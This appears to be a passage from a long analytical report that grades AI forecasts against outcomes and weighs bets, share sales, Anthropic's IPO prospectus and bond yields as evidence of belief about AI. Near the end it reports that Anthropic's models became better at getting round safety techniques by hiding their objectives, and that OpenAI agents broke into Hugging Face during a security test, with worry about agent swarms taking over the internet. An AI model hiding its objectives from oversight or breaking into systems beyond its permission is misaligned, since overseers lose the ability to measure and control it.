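| Wealth owned by the richest tenth | 71.2% (2023) | 73.2% | 75% |

Labor force participation fell by about 0.6 percentage points between January 2025 and February 2026. If it kept falling at that pace, it would be just under 60% at the start of 2030, between the two forecasts. The decline isn't yet evidence of an underclass, because retirement and lower immigration also reduce participation. Employment among people aged 25 to 54 is a better measure, since few of them are retired. At the end of 2025 it was still close to its highest level since 2001.

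The other two series show less sign of an underclass. Labour's share would have to fall by more than three percentage points in five years to match the rapid forecast. The richest tenth held a smaller share of wealth in 2023 than in 2013, when they held 73.2%. But wealth figures are published late, so they would be among the last to show a change that began in 2026.

Employment of young people in exposed jobs should react sooner, and it looks the most worrying of the series in late 2026. The number of job cuts that employers blame on AI has also risen, though employers choose which reasons to give. If AI is the cause, the gap for young workers should spread to older workers, and wages in exposed occupations should fall. So far the Stanford researchers have found little effect on older workers, and Davis found no fall in wages.

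These series can show that people are losing work but not that the loss is permanent. To show that it is, researchers have to follow the same people over time. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan did this for long-serving workers in Pennsylvania who lost their jobs in the mass layoffs of the 1980s, and found that they still earned about 25% less six years later. So a lasting loss of earning power doesn't require AI to replace most labour. The US government asks people every two years whether they lost a job in the previous three years, whether they have found another and what it pays. The next survey, due in January 2028, will be the first to cover jobs lost in 2026.

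## Track records of insiders, forecasters and sceptics

Many forecasts about AI gave dates that have now passed, and several groups have compared them with what happened. Some conclude that forecasters expected too much of AI, others that they expected too little. Both can be right, because they assessed different people on different questions.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked people to forecast several figures for the end of 2025. Epoch AI analysed the 421 responses with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. About three-quarters of respondents had professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

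The table shows the median forecasts. Some starting values include o3, a model OpenAI announced in December 2024. Annualised revenue is the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12. Respondents could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result, and the last column shows how many of those ranges contained it.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Ranges containing the result |
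|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems, where 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 72% | 88% | 81% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% | 77% |
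| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, and the median for SWE-bench Verified was 7 points too high. The largest benchmark error was on Cybench. Some respondents expected companies not to publish high Cybench scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny.

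The FrontierMath median was accurate partly by luck. People who answered before OpenAI announced o3 generally forecast too low a score, while those who answered afterwards generally forecast too high, and these errors roughly cancelled out in the combined median.

On all five benchmarks, the median forecast was more accurate than a forecast of no change, though only narrowly on SWE-bench Verified, where a forecast of no change would have missed by 9 points. On public concern, the median missed by 1.4 percentage points, while a forecast of no change would have missed by about 0.2. Most respondents expected concern to rise but remain low. Some of the few who forecast more than about 5% expected worries about jobs and safety to cause a jump, which didn't happen.

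The revenue forecast was more accurate than assuming no change, but it was still only about half the true figure. Part of the error came from the survey's starting value, which was based on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. By December the three companies' revenue was closer to $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold. Even from the correct starting value, tripling would have given only about $19 billion.

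The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score of these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to measure skill, and the outcome depended on OpenAI's own judgments. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, so nobody could score that question.

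Respondents who expected machines to surpass people by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate, with no statistically significant difference. The accuracy of their forecasts over one year therefore didn't show which group was right about the longer run.

### Benchmarks and the wider world

Benchmarks are easier to forecast than most social and economic changes. The tasks are fixed, past scores are public, and companies work to raise them. Revenue depends on prices, rivals and customers' decisions, and public concern depends on the news. When forecasters gave ranges they were 80% confident in, an average of 81% of the ranges for benchmarks contained the result, compared with 58% for revenue.

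People who follow technology are often said to underestimate progress on benchmarks and overestimate practical effects. An earlier Open Philanthropy analysis of a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes fits this pattern. Forecasters underestimated benchmark progress but overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures.

For 2025, by contrast, Ajeya Cotra graded her own forecasts as too high on nearly every benchmark and far too low on revenue, which she had put at about $17 billion. Cotra, who came third of the 421 respondents, published the grades in Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter about AI. For the end of 2026 she forecast $110 billion, with a one-in-five chance of less than $60 billion and the same chance of more than $300 billion. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports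 that OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100 billion by July.

Todd notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. Revenue grew much faster than most people expected without a large effect on jobs, so a good record of forecasting revenue or benchmarks is weak support for a forecast about unemployment.

### Experts and superforecasters

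In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about risks to humanity, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Its paper *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores their answers to 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. The superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both groups did much better than educated members of the public, but both underestimated AI progress.

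On AI, the experts' forecasts were closer than the superforecasters'. For example, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by the end of 2025. A Google DeepMind system did it in July 2025. On the logarithmic score, where a smaller loss is better, the superforecasters lost 5.4 bits and the experts 3.5.

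The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel that includes AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In one survey, the median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming-contest problems, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

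The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous problems, each with a $1 million prize. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or help substantially, by 2040. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers cited by Todd, the median date for AI solving a long-standing problem of this kind was about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one of the seven in September 2026. Nobody has formally validated it, and doing so could take years, but Todd notes that AI had also solved hundreds of other open problems by October.

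Todd graded forecasts covering roughly the previous 18 months, including his own. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, that experts did somewhat better, and that company leaders were usually a little too optimistic. He suggests that developments leaders predicted in six months usually took 6 to 18 months. Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code fits this rule if he meant Anthropic's own code.

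Todd gives two reasons why his forecasts were too low. AI progress sped up in 2024, and he assumed it would partly slow again. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as a gain of two points. On a hard test, that rise can represent as large an improvement in ability as a later rise from 10% to 20%, so adding two points a year gives forecasts that are much too low.

Todd founded an organisation that advises people to work on risks from AI, so he gains if readers think AI is moving fast. He still reports errors in both directions, including a revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 that he thinks may be too high.

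### *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*

Scenarios aren't always forecasts, but Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote in *AI 2027* that their goal was predictive accuracy. So it is fair to grade the scenario's details, even though they thought later dates were quite likely.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the real pace of change with the scenario's. If the scenario expected a change to take 12 months and it took 18, the pace was 67%. The paper estimates that overall progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. The SWE-bench Verified score was 74.5% in mid-2025, below the predicted 85%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted.

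The project got 65% by averaging within each category, such as benchmarks or revenue, and then across categories. Averaging the 15 individual predictions would have given 75%, but seven of them concerned computing power, which the project didn't want to dominate the grade. The grade for time horizons depends on which of the project's curves is used, because the chart it originally published contained an error. METR's measurements followed the corrected curve almost exactly but progressed at 66% of the pace on the published one.

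Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, raised the estimate to between 70% and 90% in August. They dropped some older predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so the new estimate isn't directly comparable with the earlier one. They said their largest error was about public concern over AI. In the scenario, China's government also brings its AI companies together in a national project by mid-2026, but they conceded that this didn't seem to have happened.

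On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI's contribution to AI research was five months ahead of the scenario, if METR's estimate for Anthropic was right. This had been one of the slowest measures in the project's earlier grades. Zvi wrote in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Kokotajlo had given such an acceleration about a 4% chance. Because the measure moved from far behind to well ahead in three months, it is too uncertain to settle how accurate the scenario is.

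*AI 2027* looks fairly accurate on benchmarks and revenue but much less accurate on what agents can do unaided at work. Naam calculates that its original chart overestimates the length of tasks that AI agents complete inside companies by a factor of more than 100. The chart was based on METR-style test tasks, and *AI 2027* had warned that real work might be much harder.

Kokotajlo had a good reputation before *AI 2027* because of a 2021 essay about what AI would be like in 2026. Astral Codex Ten praised the essay as almost entirely right. The exceptions included the timing of American restrictions on chip exports to China, which came in late 2022 instead of mid-2024 as predicted, and a predicted wave of AI propaganda that never arrived. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, also co-wrote *AI 2027*, so he had a reason to stress Kokotajlo's successes, but readers can check the essay against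 what happened.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* came out in June 2024. Two years later, three of its eight main predictions were on track, one was wrong and four could not yet be graded. Investment in AI had grown even faster than he expected, and the computing power available for AI, adjusted for better software, had grown roughly tenfold a year, as he predicted. But he expected open models, which anyone can download, to fall behind, and by mid-2026 the best Chinese open models were only months behind the leading American ones.

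Even this miss is debatable, since the very best models are still closed. But Aschenbrenner's policy advice relied on the stronger claim that American companies could keep their methods secret and so preserve a long lead. Some of his forecasts are still open, including AGI by 2027 and a government AI project by 2027 or 2028. How accurate a forecast looks can also depend on when it is graded. His rough projection of AI revenue running at about $100 billion a year looked too high in spring 2026, but OpenAI and Anthropic together passed that figure by July.

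### Annual predictions

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review led by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends with predictions for the next 12 months and grades the previous year's. Of 69 predictions made between 2018 and 2025, it counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. That is 48% correct, or 57% if partly correct predictions earn half a point. The most recent ten did worse, with two correct, five partly correct and three wrong.

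The report's predictions up to 2024 scored 75% on products and companies' behaviour, 63% on research, and 38% each on investment and geopolitics. Many misses were too early rather than entirely wrong. In 2023, for example, the report predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model within a year, but this took longer.

The predictions have no probabilities, so nobody can tell whether 57% is a good score. It would be impressive if each event had a 20% chance of happening and poor if each had an 80% chance. The report says that most of its predictions were of unlikely events, but that is its own judgment. Its staff also grade the predictions, though they publish their reasons and never change a prediction's wording afterwards.

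Predictions listed on the web forum LessWrong did much worse. The user jessicata graded 11 predictions about 2025 and found one right, one partly right and nine wrong. Eight of the nine expected too much of AI. For example, one commentator had written that an AI agent called Manus would replace half of all office jobs after six more months of improvement. The ninth was jessicata's own prediction that language models would still fail a simple word puzzle.

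AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counted one success among five settled forecasts in September 2026. These results are compatible with the finding that experts underestimated AI, because the samples differ. The institute asked everyone on its panel the same questions, whereas the two lists collected predictions that had attracted notice. Jessicata points out this selection effect, as predictions that little will change next year rarely attract notice. Typical expert forecasts on the panel were therefore too cautious even though the bold predictions that make it onto such lists tend to overestimate progress.

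### Older forecasts

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala published *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, a study of 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, some made in the 1950s and 1960s. More than a third of the forecasters expected it 15 to 25 years after they were writing. A date in that range can seem urgent, but it is distant enough that the forecaster may not have to answer for it. The clustering suggests that many dates came from habit instead of evidence, though it doesn't prove any particular forecast wrong.

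Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked much like everyone else's. Katja Grace, who runs large surveys of AI researchers, later found that they had reached this result by misreading a spreadsheet column, and they agreed. Their study therefore can't show whether expertise helps, although people still cite it on that question.

Experts have done better on narrower questions. In 2016, 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a high-school essay or folding laundry. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared these predictions with progress six years later and concluded that, taken together, they were about right. AI researchers later greatly underestimated progress in mathematics, so a good record in one period doesn't guarantee accuracy in the next.

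The best-known study of pundits covers politics and economics. From 1984 to 2003, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 28,000 forecasts from 284 experts, who gave probabilities for what would happen in various countries. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he found that they did only slightly better than chance and usually worse than simple rules that extended recent trends. Experts who appeared often in the media were less accurate than those who didn't.

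One explanation is that journalists prefer guests with a single big idea and no doubts, and such people made worse forecasts in Tetlock's study. This probably applies to both famous AI enthusiasts and famous sceptics, since both are in demand for their certainty. Listeners therefore have a reason to be less confident in a pundit's precise date, but this can't show whether the pundit is wrong.

### Executives and sceptics

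The table shows prominent claims from people who expected rapid progress and people who doubted it. Two of the claims come from outside the graded lists. Yann LeCun said on Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022 that a language model trained only on text, however powerful, would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath in November 2024, the mathematician Terence Tao predicted that its problems would resist AI for at least several years.

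| Speaker and date | Claim | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | AI will surpass radiologists within five years, so hospitals should stop training them | Wrong | AI Forecast Ledger |
| Elon Musk, 2024 | AI will "probably" be smarter than any single human in 2025 | Wrong, or mostly wrong | AI Forecast Ledger, jessicata |
| Sam Altman, January 2025 | AI agents may "join the workforce" in 2025 | Graded wrong, though programmers were using them | AI Forecast Ledger |
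| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI will write 90% of code in three to six months | Wrong for code in general | AI Forecast Ledger, jessicata |
| Eric Schmidt, July 2025 | World-class AI mathematicians are likely within a year | Looks roughly right, a little late | Todd |
| Gary Marcus, on Schmidt's forecast | It is "pure fantasy" | Looks wrong | Todd |
| Gary Marcus, 2025 | No AI system will solve more than four tasks on an agreed list by the end of 2025 | Right | jessicata |
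| Yann LeCun, January 2022 | Language models will never learn that an object moves with the table | Wrong, as chatbots soon answered such questions correctly | Lex Fridman's podcast |
| Terence Tao, November 2024 | FrontierMath will resist AI for several years at least | Wrong, with a score of 94% by September 2026 | Todd |

When the executives were wrong, they had mostly predicted things too early, while the sceptics had mostly claimed that something was impossible or far away. Marcus's successful prediction included a date and a number, and it concerned what one system could do across several different tasks. His dismissal of Schmidt concerned a single field in which computers can check many answers and AI has improved especially quickly.

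A failed prediction doesn't refute the general view behind it. LeCun was wrong about the table, but he could still be right that language models won't reach human-level intelligence. Musk could still be right that AI will surpass every person, but later than he predicted. Each would need to make another dated claim before anyone could test his view.

Counting the rows is not a reliable way to tell which side has the better record. These claims are well known because they were bold, embarrassing or impressive, and a different selection would give a different total.

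### Problems with grading

Graders can reach different verdicts about the same events. AI Forecast Ledger counted Altman's claim about agents as a miss, while the AI Futures Project judged its own prediction for 2025, that coding and research agents would begin to transform their professions, to be fairly accurate. The project cited Claude Code, which was earning more than $500 million a year by September 2025. Both verdicts are defensible, because the Ledger emphasised the workforce as a whole and the project emphasised programmers, but the project also had a reason to judge its own work kindly.

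Altman's original statement used "may", so a grader has to decide what he implied. Sceptics also make claims that are hard to grade. Marcus's 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* gave no date or measurement that could show when the wall had been passed. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) did give a date, predicting that AI would still not be "meaningfully" improving itself by the end of 2027. METR has already found that AI speeds up research at Anthropic, but people still direct that research, so the verdict will depend on how a grader interprets "meaningfully".

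Track records are also limited by a lack of settled cases. Most forecasts about AGI or mass unemployment are for 2027 or later, and the forecasts that have come due are usually about test scores, products and company revenue. Many of these resolved in the same two years of unusually fast progress, so they provide fewer independent tests than their number suggests. Forecasters who always lean towards fast progress would look skilled in this period but might look foolish after a slowdown.

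### Insiders compared with outsiders

No study has fairly compared people inside AI companies with outsiders. A fair study would ask both groups the same questions at the same time and record everyone's answers as probabilities before anyone knew the results. It would also need to cover more than the companies' own products and ask enough questions that one surprise couldn't decide the outcome.

Each existing comparison has a weakness. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament compared subject experts with superforecasters, but most of its AI experts didn't work at leading AI companies. The AI Digest survey recruited volunteers through social media and a newsletter. Todd's comparison comes closest, but it compares executives' public remarks with panel members' formal probabilities. Executives can leave their uncertainty out of a remark, and nobody knows how many other remarks Todd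 could have chosen.

Insiders sometimes know more. According to Zvi, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected AI to speed up AI development by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and METR's own staff had not expected a substantial acceleration. In September, Anthropic had estimated a factor of at least 1.5. After an 11-week investigation, METR's November report put the total acceleration at about 1.9 times the earlier pace and attributed most of it to AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). Anthropic's estimate was closer to METR's figure, and Anthropic had access to unreleased models that outsiders couldn't test. But METR's estimate relies on Anthropic's own index of its models' abilities, and a company is likely to be most accurate about its own work.

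Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It meant systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most fields, can use any software a person can, and can work alone for days or weeks. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave this about a 6% chance, under a definition precise enough to check. If it doesn't happen, Redwood will have made a better forecast than Anthropic about the whole industry, but one more result won't show whether outsiders generally forecast better than insiders.

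## Bets, prices and costly actions as evidence of belief

Before a forecast such as Anthropic's can be checked, listeners can look at what people risk on it. Someone who really expects AI to transform the economy within a few years has reason to save, sign contracts and release products differently from someone who only says so.

### Costly signals

Economists call an act a costly signal of belief if it is harder or more expensive for someone who doesn't hold the belief than for someone who does. In Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market, a degree can show employers that a worker is able even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as less able people find it much harder to finish. An expensive advertisement costs the same whether or not the advertiser believes it, so the expense alone is weak evidence of belief.

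Suppose a reputation for caution is worth $1 billion to an AI company in recruits, customers and gentler regulation. An essay about danger costs almost nothing, so careful and careless companies both publish one. Delaying a new model for three months costs $3 billion in lost sales. A company that sees a 10% chance of the model causing a $25 billion accident avoids an expected loss of $2.5 billion by waiting. Its net cost is $0.5 billion, less than the reputation is worth, so it delays. A company that thinks the model is harmless would lose $3 billion, more than the reputation is worth, so it releases the model on time.

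The delay separates the two companies only while the reward for looking careful is between $0.5 billion and $3 billion. If the reward rises to $4 billion, perhaps because the company is about to sell shares, both companies delay. Even a clear signal is evidence only of what the company believes, and the company may be wrong about the model.

### Public bets

At the end of 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, bet on whether AI would be able to do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description and making a Nobel-level discovery. If AI succeeds, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. If not, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses.

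Someone who risks S to win W breaks even on average when the chance of winning is S / (S + W). Brundage gains on average only if AI has more than a 91% chance of succeeding, which is a strong claim. Marcus gains on average if the chance is lower, so he could take the bet while believing much less than his essays suggest. But Brundage may value the attention more than the money he would give to charity three years later, so he may not have been 91% sure.

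In March 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt bet Tamay Besiroglu that by 2030 AI would not be able to write papers as good as the best of 2025, on its own and at a cost comparable to a human expert's. Besiroglu co-founded Mechanize, a company that builds training tasks for AI. Litt gave odds of 3 to 1, so the bet made sense for him if he thought AI's chance was below 25%, and for Besiroglu if Besiroglu thought it was above. In February 2026 Litt wrote that he now expected to lose. Because the bet had fixed terms, he could not later claim to have meant something else.

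Nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct, so in 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Eliezer Yudkowsky $100 upfront. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 2030. This is a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation. But a bank couldn't collect after the end of the world either, so anyone who could borrow from a bank at a lower rate should have preferred that, however likely they thought extinction was. The bet therefore shows little about Yudkowsky's own estimate of the risk.

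An offer to bet can also test a confident dismissal. Marcus wrote that there wasn't "a chance in hell" of Anthropic meeting its financial projections. Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, replied that he would bet against anyone offering odds to match that attitude. If "a chance in hell" means 1%, the odds should be about 99 to 1. But declining such an offer is weak evidence of doubt, since many people dislike gambling or don't want to tie up their money.

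### Savings, shares and contracts

In 2025 Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, told *The Atlantic* that he doesn't save for retirement because he doesn't expect the world to be around. If he is wrong, this will cost him a lot. Somebody who feared a permanent underclass would save more, but somebody who expected AI to make everyone rich might stop saving, as Soares has, so a person's savings alone can't show which future they expect.

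Investments also give people a motive to persuade others. Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund stakes money on the rapid progress he predicted, which suggests he believes his forecast, but the fund gains if he persuades other investors. Employees' share sales are hard to interpret too. In October 2025 OpenAI let current and former staff sell up to $10.3 billion of shares, and they sold $6.6 billion. People with most of their wealth in one company have good reason to sell some of it even if they expect it to do well.

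Anthropic held its initial public offering (IPO) in November 2026. About 956 million of the 980 million shares in the offering were new, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, so earlier owners supplied only about 2%. This doesn't show that they were confident in the company, because most of them couldn't sell. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that sales were restricted for up to 180 days for most holders and up to 365 days for the co-founders, though other employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day. Sales after these restrictions end will be more informative.

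Anthropic's contracts are a stronger signal. The Tech Portal puts the company's commitments at about $895 billion, nearly all for computing, with $70 billion due within a year. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that pace. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* counts $417 billion of contracts signed since late 2025 that Anthropic must pay for whatever happens. Executives who didn't expect very fast growth would have been reckless to sign them. However, the executives don't bear the whole risk, because shareholders and suppliers would share any losses. The contracts also make it more expensive for Anthropic to slow down later.

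### Filings compared with interviews

An executive who exaggerates in an interview takes a small legal risk, because American investors who sue generally have to show that the speaker was reckless or knew the statement was false. The law is stricter about a prospectus, the document in which a company describes itself to investors before selling shares. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can recover losses from the company if its registration documents contain an important falsehood or omission, even an honest mistake. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable.

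This makes companies careful about facts that others can check. In its prospectus, which became public on 26 October, Anthropic made a more modest claim about the share of code written by AI than Boris Cherny had in January.

Companies list as many possible dangers as they can, because omitting one that later occurs can lead to lawsuits, while listing it has almost no downside. Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, notes in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists are common. Anthropic's was unusually long, at 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

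Anthropic's prospectus lists human extinction as a risk, but a cautious lawyer would list it even if the company thought the chance was one in ten thousand. The table compares what Dario Amodei has said elsewhere with passages from the prospectus quoted in Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026), Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* and Yeni Şafak.

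| Subject | Prospectus | Amodei elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", with no probability | A 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity |
| Jobs | Disruption like that of earlier technologies "but greater in magnitude" | Half of entry-level office jobs could go within one to five years |
| Slowing down | Safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with less careful rivals | "We will pace the training and deployment of AI systems" |

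The prospectus is milder on all three subjects. Zvi thinks Anthropic played down the danger so that it would sound like a normal company. Another explanation is that Amodei exaggerates in public. The prospectus can't settle this, because Anthropic also wrote it to please an audience, the people buying the shares.

Specific admissions that could put buyers off are better evidence of what a company believes than the general warning about extinction. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives. As a result, the company said, its ability to measure whether the models behave as intended "may decline".

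A company's silence is harder to interpret. *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) criticizes the filing for covering risks to the public only briefly. But the law requires a prospectus to warn investors, so the brief coverage doesn't show that Anthropic ignores other people. Anthropic also declined to answer questions for *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), citing rules that restrict what companies say during an IPO.

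### Prediction markets and share prices

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, for example, $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 30 cents suggests that traders put the chance at about 30%. Traders who think the price is wrong can profit by correcting it. These markets work best when the event will be decided soon and is clearly defined, and when many people trade the contracts.

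Most of the important questions about AI concern distant events, and market prices for distant events can be badly off. Suppose everyone knows that an event won't happen within three years. A trader who buys the contract that pays $1 if it doesn't happen has to wait three years for the money. If safe bonds pay 4% a year, the trader will pay no more than 89 cents, so the opposite contract can trade at 11 cents although the event is impossible. Some exchanges reduce this distortion by paying interest on deposits. No contract can measure the chance of extinction, since nobody would be alive to collect.

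Share prices reflect the judgment of many more investors, but they combine beliefs about AI with beliefs about one company's rivals, costs and regulators. They also vary for reasons that have little to do with AI. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shares cost $83 in the IPO, opened at $111.50 and closed at just over $97. AI had not changed overnight, but the opening price valued the company 34% higher than its bankers had the evening before.

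Zvi points out that if AI killed everyone, Anthropic's shares and its bonds would perform identically. Comparing the prices of two assets therefore can't show whether investors fear extinction, but the general level of interest rates might.

### The interest-rate test

*Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, by Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish, uses long-term interest rates to test whether investors expect AI to transform the economy. People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have little reason to save, since an extra dollar will matter less to them then. They would rather spend or borrow now, and lenders can charge more. The standard formula is approximately:

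real interest rate = impatience + aversion to uneven consumption × expected growth

The real interest rate is the interest rate after inflation. Impatience is how much people prefer a benefit this year to the same benefit next year. Aversion to uneven consumption measures how much less an extra dollar is worth to people as they get richer. With impatience of 1% and an aversion of 1, annual growth of 2% implies a real rate of 3%, and growth of 10% implies 11%. A 1% annual chance of extinction adds about one percentage point to the rate, because people have less reason to save for a future that may not come.

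Through most of 2025, 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded roughly 2.5%. Under the same assumptions about impatience and risk aversion, that yield implies growth of about 1.5% a year, so investors were not expecting explosive growth.

The yields are much less informative about smaller probabilities. The table shows the 30-year real yield if investors expect 2% growth for ten years and then some chance of 10% growth for the next 20. The calculation uses the same formula, averaging the value of a bond over the two possible futures.

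| Chance of 10% growth after ten years | 30-year real yield |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 25% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 4.7% |
| 100% | 8.3% |

A 25% chance of the fastest sustained growth in American history would raise the yield by only 0.7 percentage points. The bond is worth far more to people if they stay relatively poor, so the possibility that the boom doesn't happen largely determines its price. Nobody knows people's impatience to within 0.7 points, so we can't tell from the level of yields whether investors think such a boom has a 25% chance, a 10% chance or none.

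Changes in yields can be evidence of changed beliefs, since investors' impatience probably doesn't change in a week. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, examined yields around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In the standard model, this means investors lowered their forecasts of growth, or thought extreme outcomes, good or bad, had become less likely. But there were few releases, and other economic news arrived in the same weeks. A release also moves prices only if it differs from what investors expected, so yields could fall after an impressive model if investors had expected a better one.

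A more basic objection is that the formula assumes one typical person who shares in the growth. Workers who expect AI to shift income from them to the owners of capital would save more, which would push interest rates down. Low yields could therefore coexist with widespread fear of a permanent underclass, even though they don't fit a boom that everyone shares.

Investors might also be wrong about AI. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish reply that anyone who is sure of this could profit by betting against long-term bonds. If the real yield rose from 2.5% to 5.5%, a bond that makes a single payment in 30 years would lose 58% of its price. The bet pays off as soon as other investors change their minds, well before any boom. It can still ruin someone who is right about AI but bets too early, because yields can fall for years before they rise.

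### Amodei's call to slow down

Critics have accused AI executives of using warnings as marketing, because warning that a product might end the world implies that it is powerful. Amodei's September 2026 essay is hard to judge on this point because he published it while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. Anthropic had announced in June that it had submitted a draft prospectus to regulators. That same week, Fortune (2026) reported that the company supported a pause in AI development, but only if well-resourced laboratories in several countries stopped under the same conditions.

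In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down because AI was speeding up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test in July. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the whole internet. He proposed that companies give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that laboratories in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and that governments coordinate globally. Anthropic committed only to the first proposal, and Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting" training.

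Several facts fit a self-serving reading:

- Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Amodei's company was already winning the race and preparing its IPO. A slowdown that bound everyone could help it stay ahead.
- The expensive part of the plan depended on other people. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook". A promise costs little when its condition is unlikely to hold.
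- Zvi's reading of the prospectus is that Anthropic won't slow down alone and that its core business plan is to have AI improve AI.
- Anthropic had already dropped an expensive promise. itbb, in *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, notes that the company removed its commitment to pause from its safety policy in February 2026, the month it raised $30 billion.

A sincere person might also have made a conditional offer, because slowing down alone could hand the lead to less careful rivals. Amodei's concern also predates Anthropic, since he worked on a research paper about AI's risks in 2016, about five years before the company existed. Karpf's main point, that companies shouldn't set the pace themselves, holds whether or not Amodei is sincere.

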